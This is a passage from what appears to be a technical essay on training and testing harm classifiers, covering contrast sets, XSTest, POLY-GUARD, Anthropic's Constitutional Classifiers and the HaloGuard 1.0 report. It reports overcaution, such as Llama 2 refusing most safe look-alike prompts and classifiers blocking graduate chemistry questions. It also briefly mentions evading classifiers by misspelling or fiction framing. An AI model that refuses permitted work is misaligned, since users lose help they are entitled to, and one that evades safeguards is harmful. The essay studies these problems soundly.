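The largest drop was about 25 points, on DROP. These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, and none of the tasks concerns safety. The pattern of the mistakes is more useful. On IMDb, where each set is a pair, when the model failed on a pair it almost always gave the good review and the bad one the same label. We can infer this because its consistency was 77.8%, and the formula gives a minimum of about 78% for its two accuracies. Consistency can fall slightly below the minimum because the original accuracy comes from the whole test set, not only the pivots.

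Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edited texts were harder or badly written by having researchers answer questions they hadn't written themselves, on four datasets. People scored 93.9% on the edited film reviews and 94.3% on the originals, and their scores dropped by 1.2 and 3 points on two other datasets. On Quoref, their scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's drop there may be due to harder or flawed questions.

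### Three things that resemble contrast sets

Contrast sets are easy to confuse with other kinds of altered or matched text. The table shows how each kind might use the fake bank message.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct label | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | The request for a password becomes a warning never to share it | Changes to harmless | Testing any classifier |
| Adversarial example | Someone misspells "password" until the classifier passes the message | Still harmful | Fooling a particular classifier |
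| Counterfactually augmented data | The same edit as in the contrast set | Changes to harmless | Training |
| Topic-matched negative | A leaflet about fake bank messages, written from scratch | Harmless | Training or testing |

An adversarial example changes the classifier's answer without changing the correct label. The rewrites by Redwood's contractors are adversarial examples. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a classifier's outputs while writing a contrast set, because the edits would then target that classifier's quirks.

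Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in 2020. They asked people to make minimal edits that reverse a text's label, then added the edited texts to the training data. According to the summary in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), classifiers trained only on the original texts failed on the edited ones and vice versa, apparently because each had learned patterns specific to the texts it was trained on.

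A topic-matched negative, such as the leaflet, is a boundary negative that wasn't made by editing a harmful text, so it can differ from its harmful counterpart in many ways at once. HaloGuard 1.0, a prompt classifier from Astroware AI, uses such negatives. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with a legitimate framing, such as legal, historical or forensic. The HaloGuard report presents this as an advantage over minimal edits, because the harmless texts are requests that real people might make. That is a fair point, but a classifier might then tell the harmless texts from the harmful ones by their academic tone, whereas a minimal edit would have kept the tone the same in both.

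### Building a contrast set for scams

Suppose a company uses the rule from the last section, that a scam must deceive a target and be usable. It wants to test whether its classifier learned this rule or just reacts to mentions of banks and passwords.

The first step is to choose a pivot from texts kept out of training. Here, the pivot is the fake bank message with its password request and link, plus a warning that the account will close tonight.

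Next, someone lists the features that make the message harmful under the rule: a false identity, a request for something valuable, and a way for the sender to receive it. The urgency and the choice of a bank aren't on the list, because a message that isn't urgent and imitates a parcel service can still be a scam.

The editor then changes one element at a time, including some that should make no difference.

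| Edit | Expected label | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful | The classifier misses even a plain case |
| The request becomes a warning never to share the password | Harmless | It reacts to the topic |
| The link becomes advice to ring the number on the bank card | Harmless | It ignores whether the scammer could gain anything |
| "Tonight" becomes "next month" | Harmful | It relies on urgency |
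| The bank becomes a parcel service | Harmful | It has learned "bank scams" |
| A new first line reads "Example of a scam message" | Harmless | It ignores the framing |

The last step is to check the labels blind. Labellers who didn't write the edits see the texts one at a time, mixed with unrelated ones and without the expected labels. If they saw a pair side by side, they could guess that one text was meant to be harmful and the other harmless, so their agreement with the expected labels would be weak evidence that those labels are right.

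Suppose ten labellers agree on the first five texts but split six to four on the last. The six who flag it point out that anyone can delete the first line and send the rest. The other four reply that the text as written deceives nobody. Both groups have read the text correctly, but the rule doesn't specify whether "usable" means usable as it stands or after a trivial change.

The company has to decide what "usable" means before it can score the classifier on that text. If it chooses "as it stands", a scammer can get the complete message by asking for an example. If it chooses "after a trivial change", some leaflets that quote a whole scam message will count as harmful, and their writers will have to shorten the quotations. Labellers might never have noticed the problem with an ordinary leaflet, because it differs from the bank message in so many ways that they can pass it without deciding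 what "usable" means.

Writing the edits is fairly quick. For most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edited text, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Blind labelling and arguments about the rule would take more time. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed the dataset write the edits, since crowd workers may not know which distinctions matter. For a harm category, those people would be the policy team.

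If the company also trains on contrast pairs, it should keep both texts in a pair together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier could be tested on a text after training on a nearly identical one, and its score might reflect familiarity with the topic. HaloGuard 1.0 keeps each prompt in the same set as everything derived from it, including translations.

### Evidence from safety systems

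OpenAI tried something close to counterfactual augmentation for its 2022 moderation model. An earlier version had confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. They wanted the model to learn that neither a group's name nor an insulting adjective alone makes a sentence hateful.

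They trained one model on about 90,000 public examples and another on the same data plus 69,000 curated synthetic ones. On OpenAI's own traffic, average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. (This measure summarises precision across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.)

The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast:

- The second model had much more training data. A fair control would have added 69,000 synthetic examples without the contrasting subjects.
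- The score for sexual content involving minors rose even more, from 0.592 to 0.779. Swapping a group for a blanket has no obvious bearing on that category, so either the synthetic data contained other material or the model benefited from more data in general.
- The score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.
- With a training method designed to make the model treat public texts and OpenAI's traffic alike, the same synthetic examples *lowered* the score for hate from 0.491 to 0.476.
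- Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised the score for hate to 0.843, a far larger gain.

Markov and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't fully remove the bias. The templates, as described, may be part of the reason. If the adjective is always negative and only the subject changes, the sentences that name a group are always the hateful ones. The model would also need sentences like "[group] is generous" to learn that the name by itself is harmless.

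Contrast sets have clearer value as tests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts created by minimally editing the safe prompts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The safe prompts come in ten types, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and definitions. For some types, two safe prompts share one unsafe counterpart.

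XSTest measures whether chatbots refuse, not how well classifiers judge outputs, but its results still show why both halves of a pair are necessary. The trade-off remains, even though the models tested are old.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, fully + partly | Unsafe prompts refused, fully + partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no safety prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
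| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

Llama 2 looks almost perfect when scored only on the unsafe prompts, as does the first Mistral model when scored only on the safe ones. But Llama 2 handled both the safe and the unsafe prompt correctly in only about 40% of pairs, counting partial refusals as refusals. It fully refused 24 of the 25 safe prompts with a harmless context, such as a video game or a sport. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to words like "kill" without accounting for the rest of the sentence. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they couldn't inspect Llama 2's training data.

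The correct label for some pairs also depends on the policy. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably refuse a question about staging a massacre for a television show, because people can easily get round a rule by framing a request as fiction. The same reasoning could apply to the con artist's phone script in the novel. A contrast set would show whether the classifier applies the company's policy on fiction, but not what that policy should be.

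*GLiGuard* uses XSTest as one of four benchmarks for classifying responses. This is a reasonable test of false positives, but the responses in each pair are much less similar than the prompts. A question about ending a computer process and one about killing someone differ by only a few words, while a chatbot's answers to them would presumably share very little text. A contrast set for an output classifier needs to be made by editing the outputs themselves.

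Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built paired data on a much larger scale in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and code generation. They had LLMs with few safeguards write texts that break a given rule, then used "detoxification prompting" to produce a safe counterpart on the same topic with the opposite intent. The benchmark has over 100,000 examples, and they used it to test 19 guard models.

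They report F1, recall and the false-positive rate, but not contrast consistency. F1 alone is a poor measure of whether a guard model can tell the members of a pair apart. On a balanced set, a rule that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 66.7, even though its contrast consistency would be zero. None of the 19 guard models reached that F1 on code generation (the best scored 64.0), and only one did on the EU's AI Act.

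For a balanced set, we can recover the false-positive rate from the other two numbers:

$$F = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R.$$

Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 86.6% and an F1 of 62.2 on legal texts, which implies that it flagged about 92% of the harmless ones, so it was apparently reacting to the subject. On financial texts, the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had a recall of 86.0% and an F1 of 90.4, which implies that it flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones. By the earlier formula, it would label both texts correctly in at least about 82% of pairs. These estimates assume that each area has equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and that the published scores are not averages over smaller categories.

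Kang and colleagues found that the guard models had higher precision than recall on average (70.1% and 47.9% for social media), and concluded that guards tend to avoid false alarms but miss harm as a result. As on the Safety-Flag benchmark, some of the misses probably come from rules that the guards were not designed to enforce. The pairs are also less closely matched than XSTest's, because an LLM that reverses a text's intent may change its tone and length too. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the guard relies on the intended difference.

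### Doubts about training on pairs

Several experiments from 2020 to 2022 found that training on contrast pairs often doesn't help, or that it helps in one respect and hurts in another, even though the pairs seem to show clearly where a boundary lies.

Editors tend to repeat the same edit, which can mislead a classifier. If every harmless version of a fake bank message removes only the link, the false identity and the request for a password appear equally often in harmful and harmless texts. The classifier then learns to ignore them and rely only on the link. It would miss a scam that asks the victim to reply with the password, which a classifier trained on ordinary examples might have caught.

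Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem with a simple linear model. The data has real features, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. If editors change all the real features, the model learns from the pairs to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, the model also learns to ignore the real features they left unedited, because these look just as irrelevant as the spurious ones.

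In the case that they work out, the real and spurious features are equally informative in the training data, but the spurious ones stop being informative in the test data. Let $a$ be the share of the real signal that the edited features carry. Error here means the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only the real features. If we solve their equations, a model trained without pairs has an error of $1/6$, and a model trained with them has an error of

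$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

When the edits cover every real feature, $a$ is 1 and the error disappears. When they cover only a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.3, nearly twice as high as without pairs. The two methods break even at $a = 1/2$. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from their stated assumptions, but either figure supports their point about narrow edits.)

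They then used real data to test how well models judge whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted people's edits by type and trained a separate RoBERTa model on 1,400 examples of each type. They tested each model on texts made with the same type of edit and on texts made with other types.

| Training data | Accuracy on inserted words | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on negations |
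|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions or on replaced words helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the others. Pairs with replaced phrases did better on all types of edit, probably because they cover a wide range of changes. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit but kept the amount of data fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose, so the variety of edits seems to matter more than the number of pairs.

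The results for yes-or-no questions were better. When 683 edited examples were substituted for part of a training set of 9,427, training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy on several other types of edit, in one case from 61.0% to 70.8%. Including a modest number of pairs in a large ordinary dataset may therefore be safer than training mostly on pairs. However, adding many more edited questions made the model worse on a different dataset of questions.

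Editors can also introduce new shortcuts. People often reverse a statement by adding "not", and Joshi and He found that models trained on such pairs relied more on negation. On test examples where a negation was present but irrelevant, models trained on pairs were 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. Someone who edits scam messages and always writes "never share your password" in the harmless version runs the same risk, because a scammer can add the word "never" to a real scam.

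William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that adding edited examples to the training data improved the model on new kinds of text, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. They see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, but they still consider edited examples useful for testing.

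The most relevant experiment for harm classifiers is by Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They trained models to detect sexism and hate speech, using either ordinary data alone or a mixture in which edited texts replaced some of the ordinary data. The test texts mention women or other groups, sometimes hatefully and sometimes not. The table gives the results for BERT, a small language model, on tweets and on HateCheck, a set of handwritten test cases.

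| Test | False-positive rate, ordinary data | False-positive rate, with edited texts | False-negative rate, ordinary data | False-negative rate, with edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

The models trained with edited texts missed fewer harmful texts in all four rows, but in three of them they also flagged more harmless ones. With a simpler type of model, both changes occurred in all four comparisons. Sen and colleagues worry particularly about false flags on posts in which people report abuse they have suffered.

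Their explanation is that many edits change which group the text mentions. If an editor makes a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with something else, that word appears only in the harmful version, and the model learns to associate it with harm. Similarly, if editors made every scam bank message harmless by removing the bank's name, the classifier would be more likely to flag the leaflet for pensioners. Sen and colleagues found that edits of this kind tended to produce the highest false-positive rates, at least on HateCheck, and that mixing them with other edits, such as negations, reduced the problem.

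The pairs did not necessarily make the models worse overall. Some of the change looks like a general shift towards flagging more, which a company could partly reverse by raising the threshold. For sexism in tweets, recall minus the false-positive rate rose from 20 to 30 points, so the model also got better at separating the two classes. For sexism on HateCheck, it went from 11 to 10, so the model only flagged more. We would need to compare both models' misses at the same false-positive rate to know whether the pairs made the models worse overall.

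All these experiments used small models by today's standards, and current guard models may respond differently. Joshi and He give one reason to expect less benefit. When they used the full set of edits, pairs made practically no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7% with ordinary data), but they lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%. A stronger model may already pick up most of what it could learn from the pairs. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0, a much more recent model, has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks. But its training data combines paired prompts with everyday requests, disguised attacks and translations, so we can't tell from this score how much the pairs contributed.

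### Why a contrast set can refute a classifier but not vindicate it

Gardner and colleagues say their method has "solely negative predictive power". A classifier that fails a contrast set has a wrong boundary near that pivot, but one that passes may too, because nobody can label every text near the pivot. The scam classifier could get all six versions of the bank message right and still flag a seventh, in which the bank tells customers about a real change to its login page.

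This limit applies to ordinary test sets too, as they point out, but it doesn't make a pass worthless. If a company drew 100 contrast sets at random from a well-defined collection and its classifier passed them all, it could be 95% confident that the classifier fails on less than about 3% of that collection. But experts choose the edits they consider important, so the edits aren't a random sample, and scammers look for edits that the experts didn't consider. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the edits are varied and the experts have tried hard to think of ways the classifier could go wrong.

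A failure isn't quite conclusive either, since the label may be wrong or still unsettled, as it is for the message that begins "Example of a scam message".

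## Turning a written constitution into training data

A policy team can write a few hundred contrast sets by hand, but a classifier may need hundreds of thousands of training texts. Some developers therefore have LLMs write the texts from a constitution, which here means a natural-language document that lists what the classifier must flag and what it must allow. With Cisco's labelling constitutions, an LLM labels existing texts instead of writing new ones.

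### From two lists to a training set

Anthropic published the best-known version of this method, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. Its worked example is a category for help with chemical weapons. One list covers the forbidden content, from acquiring restricted chemicals to delivering a finished weapon. A much longer list, divided into three groups, covers content the classifier should allow.

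| Group on the harmless list | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | School lab procedures; the chemistry of cooking; very basic or vague information about chemical weapons |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Creating a phishing scam; creating a fake ID |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Gardening advice; purification of natural gas; ordering a product on Amazon |

"Harmless" means only that a text falls outside this category, so the chemical-weapons classifier should let the fake bank message through. Some entries in the last group reuse words from the forbidden list, such as "purification" and "scaling up production", in innocent contexts. They look like an attempt to stop the classifier from relying on those words.

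Anthropic turns the lists into a classifier in six steps:

1. An LLM trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, writes prompts that cover the categories.
2. The same LLM writes harmful and harmless outputs for those prompts.
3. Another LLM filters out refusals.
4. Automated rewriting produces more versions of each text, for instance by rewording it or translating it.
5. Anthropic adds a fixed pool of benign prompts and outputs.
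6. Anthropic fine-tunes an LLM on all of this to score new texts.

The third step matters because even an LLM without safety training sometimes refuses. If its refusals stayed among the harmful outputs, the classifier would learn to flag "I can't help with that".

The fourth step, rewording and translation, changes a text a lot but keeps its label, which is the opposite of what a contrast set does. This teaches the classifier that language and style don't affect the label. Anthropic found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers catch more harm at the same false-positive rate, and so did adding more training data.

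The trained classifiers also did better than a larger general-purpose LLM given 32 labelled examples in its prompt. A company that starts by prompting an LLM with a rule and a few near misses may therefore benefit from training a classifier later, at least for a category where people try hard to evade detection.

For scams, the harmless list could contain awareness leaflets, genuine bank notices, and crime fiction that contains no usable phone script. Writing this list takes an afternoon, while collecting thousands of real leaflets and notices could take months.

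### One label for the text, a score at every token

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the whole text can't stop users from seeing harmful content. Anthropic's output classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the output as soon as a score passes the threshold. But each training text has only one label, which applies to the complete text.

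Anthropic's solution is to train every score to predict that final label. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_k$ be the classifier's estimate, after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, that the complete text will turn out harmful. In slightly simplified notation, the training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_k),$$

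where $\ell(y,p)$ is $-\log p$ for a harmful text and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. The sum penalises every score that is far from the final label. The other term is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. It keeps the classifier from losing what it already knows about language, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

This loss makes the harmless examples matter from the first few words. Suppose that $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless training texts begin with the same words. Their combined penalty at that point is $-n \log p - m \log(1-p)$, which is smallest when

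$$p = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If 1,000 fake bank messages and 10 genuine notices begin with "Dear customer, we have noticed", the best score for that opening is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would then stop a genuine notice before it said anything. With 1,000 genuine notices in the training data, the best score is 0.5, and the classifier has to wait for the request for a password. (A real network learns from all its texts together, so it only approximates these numbers.)

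Another adjustment makes training more like actual use by calculating the penalty from the highest score so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. Suppose a harmless text scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on its first three tokens. With the direct scores, the penalty at the third token is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. With the highest score so far, it is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20, because the earlier 0.7 still counts. For a harmful text, the classifier needs to give a high score only once and isn't penalised for lower scores afterwards.

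Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. Anthropic therefore blends the two. If $s_k$ is the direct score after $k$ tokens, then

$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j,$$

and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier could still recognise a harmful output only after the user has read most of it. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 outputs from difficult test cases, of which the full system blocked 96.7%. The researchers cut each output where the output classifier would have stopped it and had an LLM judge the part the user would have seen. The LLM judged that part harmful in 117 cases (1.17%). If its judgements are reliable, late stops seem to be a smaller problem than harmful outputs the system never blocks.

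### Training without the harmless list

The experiment proposed in the first section would keep the rule and the positive examples fixed and change only the negatives. An appendix to Anthropic's paper reports a similar experiment. The researchers trained the classifiers once with the full data and once without the synthetic texts generated from the harmless list. Both versions kept the fixed pool of benign prompts and outputs, so the second still had negative examples, but none written to show where the harmful category ends.

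Anthropic reports that including the harmless-list data improved robustness "by over 40%", which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. Robustness here means how much harm a classifier catches when its threshold is set to keep false positives within a limit, so the harmless texts helped the classifiers catch more harmful ones.

Adding harmless texts to the training data can raise recall because the threshold depends on how the classifier scores harmless texts. Suppose a company lets its scam classifier flag at most 5% of a test set of harmless texts. If the classifier was trained without leaflets, 5% of these texts score above 0.95, so the threshold has to be 0.95, and recall is only 50%. After training on leaflets, the top 5% of harmless texts start at 0.6, so the threshold can drop to 0.6, and recall rises to 90% with the same positives. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic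 gives essentially this explanation when it says that the list helps the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set the threshold.

Removing the harmless-list data also made the training set smaller, which confounds the experiment because Anthropic found separately that more training data helps. A better control would replace the removed texts with an equal number of ordinary benign ones. If the classifier did just as badly with those, we could be confident that the choice of negatives mattered and not only their number. The gain is large enough that I would expect some of it to remain under this control, but the existing results don't show how much.

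The researchers also tried leaving out each of the three groups in the harmless list, one at a time. Every omission made the classifiers worse, most clearly the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both the prompt and the output classifier. This is a little surprising, because a soup recipe ruled out almost nothing in the toy grid. Part of the effect may again come from having less data. But distant negatives also show a classifier what ordinary traffic looks like, so that it doesn't flag a text merely for being unfamiliar, and the grid leaves out this use.

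In preliminary experiments, Anthropic's researchers also extended the harmless list with topics that an earlier version had wrongly refused. Training again on the extended list reduced false positives.

### False alarms, running costs and the next generation

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a usable product. The improved classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. Anthropic had expanded the harmless list by then, but it had also changed the training data, the thresholds and the underlying model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone.

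The 0.38 points amount to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. A small average can also hide many errors near the boundary, because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on three sets of chemistry questions:

| Harmless chemistry questions | Blocked by the classifiers |
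|---|---|
| Exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from real chatbot users | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the chatbot itself refused |
| Graduate-level questions from GPQA, a science test | 26.05% |

A chemistry student would have a much worse experience than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the problem may be that small models handle advanced chemistry poorly. A scam classifier could have the same problem with a fraud investigator's questions.

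Anthropic's next version, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), keeps the synthetic training data but replaces the separate prompt and output classifiers with one that reads the output in the context of the prompt. The original output classifier read the output without the prompt, and some outputs look harmless until one knows what the user asked. The change increased the compute needed to run the system by about 50%, so the researchers added a lightweight classifier that screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic in one version. Many false positives are acceptable at this first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

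In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the chatbot's own internal activations. These numbers already exist when the chatbot writes its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, training uses the average over the last $M$ tokens,

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},$$

so that one odd token can't condemn a whole text. Anthropic also weights the loss towards the tokens that matter most for the label. The original loss pushed the score for "Dear customer" towards 1 whenever the rest of the message was a scam. With the weighting, the probe can confidently score a harmless opening as harmless even if harmful content follows.

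Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% more computation and refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, which it describes as an 87% drop. The drop is measured from an earlier rate of 0.38%, which came from different traffic, wasn't clearly above zero, and was for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first-generation method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so the improvement may be larger. People Anthropic invited to try to get past the classifiers found it hard but not impossible, and had the least success with the newest version.

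A classifier that reads the prompt may mistake a safe response for a harmful one when the prompt is harmful, as SEA-SafeguardBench found with other classifiers. Few ordinary users send such prompts, so these mistakes would barely affect the average, and the 0.05% wouldn't reveal them.

Anthropic lists targeted examples near the line between allowed and disallowed content as a promising direction for future work. Even its latest classifiers could evidently still benefit from better examples of allowed content close to that line.

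### HaloGuard's paired constitution

HaloGuard 1.0 (July 2026) applies the same approach to many harm categories at once. It classifies prompts, so its results may not carry over to output classifiers. All the figures below come from its developer.

*HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 constitutions, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of them cover harmful areas such as fraud or violence, along with the permitted content closest to each. The other 17 cover general harmless topics, such as programming and cooking.

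Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with innocent texts and the kinds of innocent text that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the innocent texts include fire investigation reports and fire science education. These lists determine which boundary negatives the generator writes. A scam subcategory for fake bank messages could list "verify your account" as a shared phrase, and leaflets and genuine bank notices as the innocent texts.

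The software that assembles the data reports an error if any harmful subcategory lacks its harmless counterpart. Each counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles and refers to real laws, cases or agencies. A search-based check during development found errors in about 3% of these references.

The developer uses different data to reduce each of two kinds of false positive. A classifier that flags the leaflet because it quotes a scam needs more boundary negatives. One that flags a recipe because of an aggressive tone or unusual formatting needs more general harmless text. Of the 1,259,451 training and test prompts, 35.0% are harmful texts, 47.9% are boundary negatives and 17.2% are general harmless texts.

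HaloGuard's pipeline is also designed to keep the classifier from using the generator's style to predict labels. LLMs tend to write cleaner and longer prompts than people do, so the generator imitates the length and tone of real prompts for both labels. When the pipeline wraps a harmful request in role-play or code, it does the same to harmless ones, so that the wrapping doesn't indicate the label.

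The smaller model has 0.8 billion parameters. Its average F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks comes with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The best other open model in the comparison averages 87.0 with 7 billion parameters. For HaloGuard's own 4-billion-parameter model, the average F1 is about 92, but the error rates are inconsistent. One table gives 4.7% false positives and 7.7% false negatives, and another gives 3.5% and 9.6%. We therefore can't tell whether the larger model mainly catches more harm or mainly raises fewer false alarms. (The developer also argues that many of the apparent misses are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels.)

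The benchmarks aren't entirely independent of the training data. The pipeline took phrasing and hard examples from the training portions of datasets behind four of the seven benchmarks, though it never used their test portions. Some competing models have probably benefited from similar overlap.

HaloGuard 1.0 reports no comparison between models trained with and without the pairs. Such a comparison would be very useful, because pairs often failed to help in the experiments from 2020 to 2022. It would also take little compute by the standards of the field, since training the smaller model took eight hours on two graphics processors.

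### Faults in generated data

The most useful part of the HaloGuard report may be its account of what went wrong. Several of the faults came from expanding the data to 46 languages.

| Fault | Likely effect on the classifier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An early version translated only the harmful prompts | It treats non-Latin script as a sign of harm | Translate both halves of each pair |
| A translation model refused in Swahili, and the pipeline stored its refusal as a harmless prompt | It learns from texts that no user would send | Compare each translation with known refusals |
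| Some translations repeated the same words in a loop, as in over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output | It learns from gibberish | Drop highly repetitive texts |
| An LLM that checked translations rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones in Amharic | It sees too few harmful prompts in Amharic | Switch off this check for some African languages |
| Translated harmless texts swamped the English ones | It misses more harm in English | Limit how many texts each language contributes |

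The first fault is a clear case of a bad contrast class. All the training texts in non-Latin scripts were harmful, so the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, even though each label was correct and nobody had written a rule about Chinese.

The check dropped for Amharic was meant to catch translations that make a harmful request milder. Without it, some prompts labelled harmful may no longer be harmful, and the remaining filters detect only refusals and repetition.

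Translating both halves of each pair didn't fully solve the problem with languages. The table compares each group's share of harmful texts in the training data with the rate at which the models flag its harmless prompts.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False-positive rate, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
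| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |

The smaller model flags roughly two-thirds of harmless prompts in the last two groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a shortage of harmful training texts in these languages, but the table doesn't support that. The other non-English groups have an even smaller harmful share and far fewer false positives. Too few harmful examples would also be more likely to make the model miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones. The cause may instead be the quality of the harmless texts, which weren't checked for whether translation had preserved their meaning.

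The Indic rate probably comes from Hindi alone, and the Southeast Asian rate from Thai alone. The developer also tested the models on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of prompts in 17 languages (from a different project than the POLY-GUARD benchmark), and presents the matching average scores as agreement between two independent evaluations. But if we average the table's rates over those 17 languages, which include no other Indic or Southeast Asian language, we get exactly the published averages, so the two evaluations appear to be the same one. If so, we know that the models do badly in Hindi and Thai, but not how they do in Tamil or Vietnamese.

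In the English row, the smaller model flags 22.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.3% on the seven English benchmarks, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on the test.

### When more synthetic data hurts

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that adding bulk synthetic data to a moderation model's training set lowered its performance. They had an LLM generate twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained. They labelled each example as undesired or safe according to what the prompt had asked for, without checking the labels individually.

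Smaller batches from the same kind of generator did improve the model noticeably. For rare categories, OpenAI showed the LLM a few existing harmful texts, had it write more, and sent the results to people for labelling. Another batch contained 69,000 curated examples with contrasting subjects. These batches differed from the bulk data in size as well as in checking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either, but Markov and colleagues suspect that noise kept the bulk data from helping.

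Wrong labels in synthetic data do more harm to a company that already has good data. Suppose 2% of a company's 100,000 labelled texts are mislabelled. Adding 200,000 synthetic texts, 20% of them mislabelled, would raise the overall share to 14%. A company with only 500 labelled texts might still gain from the same synthetic data, because it has little good data to dilute. This fits the earlier studies that Markov and colleagues cite, which mostly found benefits when labelled data was scarce.

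Later results limit OpenAI's finding but don't overturn it. Anthropic's classifiers learned mostly from synthetic texts and improved as the amount grew, so large quantities of synthetic data aren't harmful in themselves. But Anthropic used a much better generator and filtered the texts. Unlike OpenAI, it also didn't add them to a large set of human labels, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

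Anthropic also dropped a batch of automatically generated "benign" examples for its chemical-weapons classifiers because they were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. Near misses carry the same risk. These boundary negatives are valuable because they are close to the line, but an LLM asked to write them will sometimes produce harmful text that is still labeled "harmless". HaloGuard's pipeline has an LLM check each boundary negative and rewrite any that have drifted into usable instructions. For the hardest cases, such as a novel that contains most of a phone script, a person should probably decide whether the text is harmless.

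### Does the generator widen the definition or repeat it?

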